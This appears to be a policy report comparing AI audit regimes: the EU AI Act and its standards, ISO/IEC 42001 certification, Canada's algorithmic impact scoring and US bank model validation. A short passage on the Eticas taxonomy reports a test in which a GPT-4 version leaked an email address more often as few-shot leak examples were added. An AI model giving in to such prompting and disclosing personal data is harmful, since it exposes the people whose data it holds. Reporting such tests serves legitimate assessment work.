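Starting with internal control can be justified because few organisations have experience of certifying AI, and a weak audit can be worse than none. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other headings in Annex III, but it must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

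The Omnibus also addresses the competence of notified bodies by requiring applicants to specify which kinds of AI they want to assess, using a list that distinguishes between, for example, image-processing systems, generative AI and AI agents. A body that knows X-ray machines will therefore have to show that it also understands their software. Bodies already approved under product law can for now assess AI in the products that law covers if authorities have checked some basic requirements, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

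Still, the amount of outside scrutiny within the high-risk tier doesn't follow risk very closely. It depends largely on which products the EU regulated before AI. Software that reads medical scans will probably go to an outside assessor because medical device law already required one, but software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits won't, even though a fault in it could leave thousands of families without money for food.

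### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a particular EU law. CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, are responsible for developing the standards for the AI Act. Once they publish a standard, the Commission reviews it, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If the standard accurately reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

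From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. If a harmonised standard said how to test a hiring tool for accuracy, for example, a provider that ran the tests properly wouldn't have to defend its own interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy. An authority that still thought the tool was too inaccurate would have to prove it. Providers may show compliance in some other way, but then they have to make the argument themselves.

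The presumption of conformity gives providers a strong reason to use harmonised standards, which in practice will supply many of the criteria for assessing high-risk AI. It also makes a badly written standard more harmful. If a standard were as vague about testing as the American one for DNA software, a provider could gain the presumption without showing that its system works.

Harmonised standards will reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems. Until such standards cover the requirements, every provider of a biometric system needs a notified body to assess it. Once the standards are ready, a provider that applies them in full can choose internal control instead. The EU is in effect treating a good standard as a substitute for an outside assessor, even though a good standard doesn't ensure that a company applies it carefully.

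### Where the European standards stand

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements for AI providers' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new rules on technology, it became a harmonised standard on 14 October.

Because EN 18286 is a management system standard, a provider that follows it can expect authorities to presume only that its quality management system is adequate. They won't presume that its hiring software is accurate or treats women fairly, because the standards covering those questions were still in preparation.

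The committee responsible has been behind schedule for some time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked it to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this step as exceptional.

At least one standard will miss that target. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* tracks a draft on cybersecurity for AI systems, which was due to go out for comment and voting in August 2025 but went out in May 2026. Publication is forecast for January 2027, and the Commission must then review the text before the standard can give a presumption of conformity.

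The public has little chance to follow this work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing standardisation projects. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the issue in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Secrecy matters more here than it would for a standard on plug dimensions, because the drafters are helping to decide how much error or discrimination a hiring tool may show before it counts as faulty.

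### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The duties for uses in Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

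According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the EU postponed the date mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. This is a fair point, especially for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards, their providers would have needed notified bodies before the arrangements for designating them were ready.

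Banks, whose credit scoring falls under Annex III, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026). They still had to start disclosing their chatbots to customers in August, because the Omnibus left that duty in place.

The delay worries people who want more protection, but it also has critics who think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus didn't fix this. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time. If the requirements are wrong, companies will still face them after the 16-month delay.

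One objection to the delay is that it leaves applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants without the Act's protection for longer. The effect could also outlast the delay, because a system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that launches a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without doing a conformity assessment. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch the model by the start of August 2026 to qualify.

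Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. For private companies, the exemption may matter less than it seems, because AI products change quickly. But providers now have a reason to argue that a new version isn't a significant change, and the Omnibus doesn't define how much change is significant.

The postponement also sets an awkward precedent, because experts from companies that the Act regulates help to write the standards, and those companies have now seen that late standards can delay the law. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, which should weaken the incentive to go slowly. But if important standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, the EU will hear the same arguments for another extension. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on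 monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the duties apply to the uses in Annex III.

### International standards already in use

Companies that want a certificate before then can seek one under ISO/IEC 42001, an international management system standard published in 2023. Any organisation that develops or buys AI can use it. The organisation must adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its own performance, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An outside certification body then reviews the records, interviews staff and decides whether to issue a certificate.

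ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, so that the people who audit an AI management system have suitable knowledge and their employer is impartial. An accreditation body such as UKAS can use the standard to check a certifier. The certifier then examines the company, but in most cases only the company tests the software.

Even under impartiality rules, the auditee still pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading the independence of audits of AI agents from 0 to 3. An auditor that is a separate organisation but is paid by the auditee gets 2 for independence from the client. Evidence is graded separately, and logs that the provider could have altered get only 1. The overall grade is the lowest of the separate grades, so an impartial certifier that relied on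 its client's own logs would get 1. The scheme doesn't measure whether the auditor asks the right questions, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that a badly designed audit can get a high grade even though its findings are irrelevant.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such an assessment but doesn't specify much of the method. Because ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, a company can't get a certificate for following it.

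A standard can tell a company to assess fairness without giving an auditor anything to measure. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) treats this problem as the hardest part of auditing. It cites a count of at least 74 lists of AI risks, almost none of which explain how to test for the risks they name. The paper comes from Eticas, a company that sells audits and so has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap, but its worked example shows what a usable criterion looks like.

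The example uses published results from tests of whether a 2023 version of GPT-4 reveals an email address from text it has been given. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials with no prompting towards a leak, 51% after it was shown one example of a leak, and 84% after three examples. Eticas puts any rate of 60% or more in its worst severity band and grades the model on its worst result, so the model gets an E. Averaging the three results would give 45% and hide how easily the model's protection breaks down.

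Other auditors can see the 60% threshold and could disagree with it. But Eticas has published its thresholds in full only for this example and keeps the others for its own commercial use. Two companies could therefore test for the same risk and give different grades, and the public would not be able to tell why.

Many organisations also use the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023 and supplemented with a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It offers voluntary advice on governing, identifying, measuring and managing risks. It isn't an audit standard, because it has no pass marks and doesn't prescribe how an auditor should reach a verdict. If a company says it follows the framework, customers learn something about its approach but can't infer that anyone has checked it.

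### A certified company with a faulty credit score

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave out a lot. Suppose a company that sells credit-scoring software to banks has a certificate covering the software's development. The certifier has seen a fairness policy, a named manager responsible for it, an impact assessment and a plan for testing each new version. It has also sampled the records and confirmed that staff ran the tests and the manager approved the results.

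This is useful information. A bank can reasonably expect the company to know which version it is selling, investigate complaints and have someone who can stop a release. A company without these practices would probably make more mistakes and take longer to notice them.

Suppose that 8,000 people with long credit histories and 2,000 with short ones apply to a bank that uses the software. Many of the people with short histories are young or have recently moved to the country. The software approves 6,000 people in the first group and 600 in the second. In both groups, 5% of the approved borrowers fail to repay, the rate the software predicted. The company's test plan compares predictions with repayments, so the software passes.

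The bank has no repayment records for the people it turned down. Suppose half of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. The software then wrongly rejected 1,000 of the 6,700 reliable borrowers with long histories (15%) and 700 of the 1,270 with short histories (55%). This gap arose even though the company followed its procedures, as the certifier correctly said.

To find the fault, an auditor would need evidence about the rejected applicants. A credit bureau might have records of how they repaid loans from other lenders. Or the bank could lend to 100 randomly chosen people whom the software had rejected. If 50 of them repaid, the true repayment rate among rejected applicants would probably be between 40% and 60%, which is enough to reveal a serious problem. The bank would lose money on the other 50 loans, so it is unlikely to run the experiment unless someone requires it,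 and ISO/IEC 42001 does not.

The AI Act will impose more specific duties on this product. Credit assessment is one of the Annex III uses whose deadline has moved to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The exemptions don't apply to a score that profiles people. The Act also requires training data to be suitably representative. Records that cover only approved borrowers may well fail this requirement, but under internal control the company itself decides whether they do.

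| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have procedures for finding unfair results? | An outside certifier checks | The company checks |
| Did staff follow those procedures? | The certifier checks a sample | The company checks |
| Does the score predict who will repay? | The certifier need not test this | The company tests and documents it |
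| Does the score reject more reliable borrowers in one group? | The certifier need not test this | The company decides how to examine it |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the company a presumption of conformity with the Act either. EN 18286 is the quality management standard that does. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the draft included an annex comparing it with ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company may be able to reuse much of its paperwork. A company that met both standards could still sell the faulty score, because neither includes a method for finding out what happened to the people who were rejected.

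Testing for ethnic bias would raise a further problem, since banks often don't record their customers' ethnicity. In New York, auditors without such data guessed it from names. The AI Act lets providers use sensitive personal data to detect bias if no other data would work, and the Omnibus extended this permission to the organisations that use high-risk systems. The company must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. These conditions protect customers' privacy, but they could also stop an independent auditor from repeating the company's test.

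An outsider may still examine the score after it goes on sale. National authorities can demand the company's documentation and investigate a system they suspect of breaking the rules. But they need a reason to suspect this one, and the people it wrongly rejects usually know only that the bank turned them down.

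## Canada's four impact levels for automated government decisions

Canada's federal government requires each department to fill in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about its own system, whereas the EU's high-risk tier depends mainly on lists of uses and products. The score puts the system on one of four impact levels, and the department's duties grow with the level. At the lowest level, the department can let the software decide alone and needs no outside review. At the highest, it must get two expert reviews, have a human make every final decision, and get permission from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers.

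These rules come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. They apply to the government's own decisions, not to those of private companies.

### Which systems need a score

The directive covers systems that make or support an "administrative decision", meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa, refusing a benefit or opening an investigation into someone's conduct. It applies even if a human makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department needs an assessment even for software that only summarises an applicant's file for the officer who decides. The directive's scope is much wider than that of New York City's hiring law, where coverage depends on how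 much weight the employer gives the software's score.

The software doesn't have to use AI. A set of hand-written rules counts if it replaces or assists someone's judgement, but software that only applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, doesn't count.

The directive's main gaps depend on who runs a system and how old it is. It covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as many of the rules as they safely can. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them.

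Most of these exemptions have little to do with how much harm a system could cause. The revenue agency, for instance, has software that looks for fraudulent transactions using billions of past records, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the government's public register of AI systems.

### How the score works

According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

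| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people affected, any new legal authority needed | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable for it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning, how it uses protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
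| Impact | Effects on rights, health, finances and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Use of personal information, security classification, measures against bias | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, produce a mitigation score for what the department has done to manage the risks. Four, worth 10 points, are about whom the department consulted. The rest cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, including whether the system keeps an audit trail.

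The mitigation score matters only if it reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points. The tool then deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Below 62 points, it deducts nothing. The level depends on the resulting score as a percentage of the maximum:

| Level | Impact | Percentage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | 0–43 |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 |
| III | High | 51–75% | 86–127 |
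| IV | Very high | 76–100% | 128–169 |

(The last column assumes that the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage.)

### Can good paperwork lower the level?

The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes the immigration department's assessment of software that sorts temporary visa applications. In a hypothetical assessment of a similar tool, a department might give it 13 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 6 for the decision, 28 for impact and 31 for data. The raw impact score would be 96, or 57% of the maximum, which would put the tool at Level III.

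If the department has 61 mitigation points, the tool stays at Level III. With 62, the score drops by 15% to 81.6, or 48% of the maximum, and the tool moves to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision on each application.

The 15% deduction for good paperwork can lower a system by one level at most, and only if its raw score is close enough to the boundary. A tool with a raw score of 110 would drop to 93.5 and stay on Level III. The deduction is largest for the riskiest systems, because 15% of a higher score is more points. On Level IV, raw scores from 128 to 150, more than half of those possible, would drop to Level III. On Level II, only scores from 44 to 50, about a sixth of those possible, would drop to Level I. This seems backwards, since relying on weak safeguards is most dangerous where the possible harm is greatest.

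The mitigation questions mostly cover whether the department has certain procedures, such as a process for checking its data, rather than how well they work. A department could earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because the other questions are worth up to 67 points.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. If the first result is just above the boundary between two levels, the department has a reason to collect the mitigation points it needs to drop a level before the second assessment. Some of the extra measures will protect people, but they probably do not make up for losing the human decision.

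### Adding up unlike harms

The questions about data are worth slightly more points than the questions about impact. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision and zero in the other four areas would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. A system with zero for impact and decision and the maximum in the other four would have 109 points, or 64%, and be at Level III.

Neither system is realistic, since software that can ruin someone's life usually relies on sensitive data too. But severe potential harm doesn't guarantee a high level. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, yet a system with such effects could score at Level II if its data and algorithm were simple.

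It might be better to add a minimum of Level III for any system whose effects could be both severe and irreversible, whatever the other answers in its assessment. Eticas follows similar logic when it grades a model on its worst test result instead of the average.

The tool also handles missing knowledge badly. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This makes sense for the mitigation questions, where a department that can't point to a safeguard gets no credit. But on the risk questions, a department that has never checked how its system performs for disabled people could get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

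### What each level requires

The government revised the directive in June 2025. The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft it published for consultation seven months earlier, so some details of the final wording may differ.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the government uses the system | Yes | Yes | Yes, pointing to the published explanation | As Level III |
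| Explanation | General description of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Human involvement | System can decide alone, but staff can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | As Level III |
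| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain individual decisions is one of the more useful requirements. If a Level II system contributed to refusing someone a benefit, the department would have to tell the person which factors mattered most and how officers used the system's output.

The draft is somewhat stricter than the 2023 text, which required no notice or training at Level I and no special approval at Levels I and II. It also requires departments to test for accuracy as well as bias, to record complaints and cases where staff overrule the system, and, before launch, to send the Secretariat a summary of how they comply.

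A Level IV system needs more reviewers and a more senior signature than a Level I system, but its testing requirements are no more demanding. Every department must set up processes to test its data and model before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. Neither the 2023 text nor the draft sets a minimum number of test cases or a maximum error rate, even for Level IV.

Requiring a human decision may also protect people less than it appears to. In the hospital case, doctors had the final say but did little to correct the software. Das and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools that recommend actions or direct officers' attention. One of their examples is a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing employers' requests to hire foreign workers. An officer who reads mainly the highlighted parts still makes the final decision, but the software has influenced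 what that decision is based on.

### Peer review as a graded duty

Peer review is the directive's main outside check. As described in the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, it is weaker than an independent audit, but it is easy to mistake for one. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada, describes Level IV as requiring an independent audit.

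The department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The reviewer can be an academic, a researcher from a campaign group, a contractor or an expert from another part of government, and normally has at least five years of relevant experience. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest that the reviewer must disclose and the department must manage. It also warns against pairs of departments reviewing each other's systems.

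The reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the evidence to confirm that the level is right. If any discrepancies could change the assessment, the review stops until the department has dealt with them. The reviewer then goes through documents on subjects such as data quality, fairness and security. The reviewer should have access to the model "where possible", but doesn't have to reproduce the department's results. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

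The reviewer's report separates major issues from minor ones and recommends changes. The department writes a response, which can explain why it rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister considers both documents before launch. Major issues often require substantial changes before launch, but the guide gives the reviewer no power to stop it. The department must publish the report or a plain-language summary, and may also publish its response.

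This review is closer to advice than assurance by the standard of the DRCF, the British regulators' forum. The reviewer has a checklist but no threshold for passing, and can rely entirely on documents the department supplies. At Level IV, two independent reports make it less likely that a serious problem goes unnoticed because one reviewer was lenient, but the department picks both reviewers.

Departments score their own systems, so it is sensible to have an outsider check the level. But the score determines whether this check happens at all. If a department wrongly scores a Level II system as Level I, no peer review will take place to catch the mistake. The Secretariat could fix this fairly cheaply by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers.

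The directive makes a proper audit possible. When a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit or investigation, and to let outside parties do so. Auditors in New York often lacked this kind of access because vendors held the data. But the directive doesn't require anyone to use this right regularly.

### What is known about compliance

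There doesn't appear to be an official count of the assessments departments have published, in total or by level. Besides the visa software, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists assessments of systems for work permits, passports and a disability benefit for veterans.

Departments' assessments are supposed to be on the portal, "and some are", Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. Others are probably missing, but outsiders can't work out how many departments have failed to publish without a list of all the systems that need an assessment.

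The AI register that the government launched in November 2025 covers 409 systems in 42 institutions, but dividing the number of published assessments by 409 would be a poor way to measure compliance. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use and only 39% were in production, so many of them may not need an assessment. The directive also covers simpler software that an AI register could leave out.

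The register's main fields, as Das and colleagues list them, also omit the impact level. The border agency's entry for SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, shows that the system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other. But readers must search elsewhere to find out whether the agency has assessed it. Scassa proposes linking each entry to its assessment, which would make missing assessments much easier to notice.

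Das and colleagues studied what the register discloses, not whether departments obey the directive. They found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. This finding is more about transparency than training, because departments may train their staff well without mentioning it in the register.

The register may improve in its next version. The Government of Canada consulted the public on that version between January and March 2026 and planned to publish a report on the responses in the autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

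### How the government has revised the rules

The directive was due for review every two years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* covered problems with the directive's scope, its rules on explanations and peer review, and the timing of published assessments. The resulting amendments of April 2023 widened the scope and added measures on bias testing and data governance, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

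The fourth review led to the June 2025 revision, which strengthened the rules on transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* now has 65 risk questions and 41 mitigation questions, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier version. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line, according to SCITUS.

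The November 2024 draft would also have the Secretariat publish a yearly summary of what departments report. If the summary included the number of systems at each level and the number without a published assessment, it would fill the biggest gap in the evidence. The draft also dropped the directive's section on consequences, which let the Treasury Board use any measure allowed by Canada's law on public finances against departments that didn't comply. Other government policies may still allow penalties, but it is hard to know when to use them without figures on compliance.

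### Why fixed, public duties still help

The scoring is crude, but a department can't negotiate its duties once it has an impact level. The Treasury Board set the duties for each level in advance for every department, whereas platforms audited under the EU's Digital Services Act supply many of their own benchmarks. To get lighter duties, a department must change its answers or its safeguards, and it must publish the final assessment before launch.

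Publishing the assessments lets outsiders challenge a score. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance tool give it 30 risk points and place it at Level I, based on an older version of the questionnaire. The tool identifies claims where a recalculation wouldn't change anything, apparently so that officers can skip them. Officers still do the recalculation if a client asks about a file.

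This safeguard depends on clients knowing they have a reason to ask. At Level I, the rules at the time required neither peer review nor notice that the government was using the software. Someone whose claim the tool wrongly flagged could have lost money without learning that no officer had recalculated the claim. Anyone can spot this weakness by reading the published assessment, without access to the software. The November 2024 draft would partly address it by requiring notice at Level I.

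## How banks validate their models under US supervision

In a large US bank, the staff who check a model can restrict or reject it, and they keep checking it after launch. Canada's peer reviewers examine a system before launch and cannot stop it. US bank supervisors have expected banks to work this way since April 2011, when they issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Bank employees do most of the checking, so it is closer to a first-party audit than a third-party one, but government examiners can inspect their work. In 2026 the supervisors replaced the guidance with a shorter, looser version.

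### The guidance in force in late 2026

The current text is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The 2011 guidance told banks to review every model at least once a year. The loosening began in October 2025, when the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) told community banks, which are mostly small and local, that they could decide how often and how thoroughly to validate their models. The 2026 revision sets no yearly minimum for any bank. It states that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually many or complex models may need it too.

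The revision also weakened the guidance. SR 26-2 says that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds an untested model therefore can't just cite the guidance, and has to show a violation or an unsafe or unsound practice.

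Another footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers conventional machine learning, such as a typical credit score. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the revision, said the agencies would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI, but they don't appear to have done so yet. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit scores.

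In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners named after the US administration's new term for AI. It suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

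State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI.

### Which models count, and which matter most

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. Software that predicts whether a borrower will default is a model, but a spreadsheet that adds up a branch's costs or a fixed rule that rejects applicants under 18 is not. The 2011 definition didn't include the word "complex".

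A model can cause harm because it is wrong, or because a good model is used for the wrong purpose. A model that predicts loan defaults, built on the records of middle-aged homeowners, might work well for them and badly for students. Both are "model risk", which the 2011 guidance defined as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused results. The new definition refers to "adverse financial consequences". Neither version lists harm to customers among its examples.

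To manage this risk, a bank needs to know which models it has. The old guidance, reproduced in full in the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. It also told them to record each model's purpose, inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common practice. An examiner can pick a model from the inventory and ask for its validation report, whereas New York City's inspectors have no list of the hiring tools employers use.

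The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's business depends on the model, measured for instance by the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement usually ranks above one that doesn't. The bank also considers how likely the model is to be wrong, given its complexity, assumptions and data.

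The guidance gives no scoring formula like the one in Canada's questionnaire, so banks have a lot of discretion. Under the guidance, banks should also consider their models together. Ten models that rely on the same house price forecast could all fail at once, even if none matters much alone.

### Effective challenge

The central idea in both versions is "effective challenge", or critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The 2011 guidance says effective challenge requires incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should generally not have built it, use it or have a stake in whether it passes. They need to understand the mathematics and the business. The guidance also suggests tying their pay to the quality of their reviews.

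Many of the auditors in earlier sections lacked influence. In a bank that followed the 2011 guidance, however, validators could take their findings to senior managers, and risk-control staff could restrict a model's use. If validators found a significant fault, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly limit its use until someone fixed the fault. The guidance also suggested checking whether validators had influence by looking for cases where their work had changed a model, which is a good test for any audit regime.

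Banks need people from outside the business unit to validate models partly because, as the 2011 guidance warned, a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trader will probably object to a model that overstates the risk of a trade, since it may force the trader to sell, but has less reason to object to one that understates the risk.

SR 26-2 still asks for expertise, independence and standing within the organisation. But it says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. A separate department can indeed rubber-stamp models, but this position may make it harder for an examiner to object when validators and developers report to the same manager.

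### The three elements of validation

Validators begin with **conceptual soundness**, or whether the model's design suits its purpose. They examine the data, assumptions and evidence behind the developers' choices. They may also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, which suggests that the model is unstable. The 2011 guidance called for developers to identify and justify any stand-in data. Under that guidance, the makers of the hospital software would have had to justify using medical spending to represent medical need, even if they predicted spending accurately.

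**Ongoing monitoring** starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds still work, that nobody has changed the code without approval, and that customers still resemble those in the original data. They may compare the model's results with those of another model. They also track overrides, cases where an employee rejects the model's answer. If overrides are common or usually turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

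**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. The test should cover the same length of time as the forecast, so a 12-month forecast needs 12 months of results. Because that is a long wait, the 2011 guidance recommended supplementing back-testing with early-warning measures.

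Neither version of the guidance sets a pass mark, but the 2011 version expected banks to choose acceptable levels of error in advance and to adjust or rebuild models that consistently exceeded them. The DNA laboratories' reports lacked this step. A bank can choose a lax threshold, but an examiner can ask it to justify the choice.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions, for instance when there is an urgent business need, if the bank tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting its use.

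### A default model and a staffing forecast

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets has two models. One predicts the chance that each borrower in an $8 billion loan portfolio will default within a year. The other predicts how many customers will visit each branch next week, so that managers can plan shifts. (All the figures and intervals in this example are invented.)

If the default model predicts that 2% of the money lent will go into default and the true figure is 3%, an extra $80 million of loans will default. If the bank recovers half of that, it loses $40 million that it hadn't planned for. The branches spend $2 million a month on wages, so a staffing forecast that is 10% too high for a month wastes about $200,000. The first error costs 200 times as much, so the default model deserves far more work.

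| | Default model | Staffing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | An independent team studies the data, assumptions and code, builds a simpler rival model and tests both on data from a recession | A colleague from another team reads a short description and checks that the forecast allows for public holidays |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monthly report on changes in applicants, missing data and overrides | Automatic weekly report |
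| Outcomes analysis | Late payments every quarter, defaults after 12 months | Visitors compared with the forecast each week |
| Full validation | Before use, every two years and after any major change | Before use, then only if errors grow or the use changes |

Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would also have reviewed both models every year, although a review could just confirm earlier work. If the staffing forecast only averaged the last four weeks, it wouldn't count as a model under SR 26-2 because it would be simple arithmetic.

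The validators could back-test the default model by taking 20,000 loans with a predicted 2% chance of default within a year. They would expect 400 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 360 and 440, so 600 defaults would be strong evidence of a fault. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, which widens the plausible range, so the validators would need to work out whether the model was wrong or the economy had changed. They could also track late payments in the first three months, which could reveal a problem well before the year was over.

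Overrides can also give evidence about whether the model rejects people who would repay. If loan officers approve 500 applicants whom the model would have turned down, and these borrowers repay as reliably as everyone else, the model may be too strict. But the officers probably picked the most promising applicants, so a random lending experiment, like the one described for the certified credit score, would give better evidence.

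The ranking can change without any change to the software. If the bank started using the staffing forecast to decide which branches to close, an error could cost much more and be harder to reverse. SR 26-2 expects banks to watch for such changes, even in models they have ranked immaterial.

### Who checks the validators

A bank's internal auditors check whether the validation process works. Under the 2011 guidance, they verify that the inventory is complete, that validations happen on time and that validators have the skills, standing and incentives to report problems. They report their findings to the board or its delegate. An auditor who has helped validate models shouldn't also judge the overall process.

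Examiners from the supervising agency then review the bank. The largest banks have permanently assigned examiners, which gives the agency a constant source of information, whereas New York City's agency mainly waited for complaints. Regulators began asking about AI in routine examinations in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

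Examiners' questions only help if the examiners can act on a bad answer. Even before 2026 the guidance wasn't law, but it set out "supervisory expectations", and a bank that ignored them could expect criticism from its examiners. SR 26-2 removes much of this pressure. The agencies have also made it harder in general for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged the agencies to reverse these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

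### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

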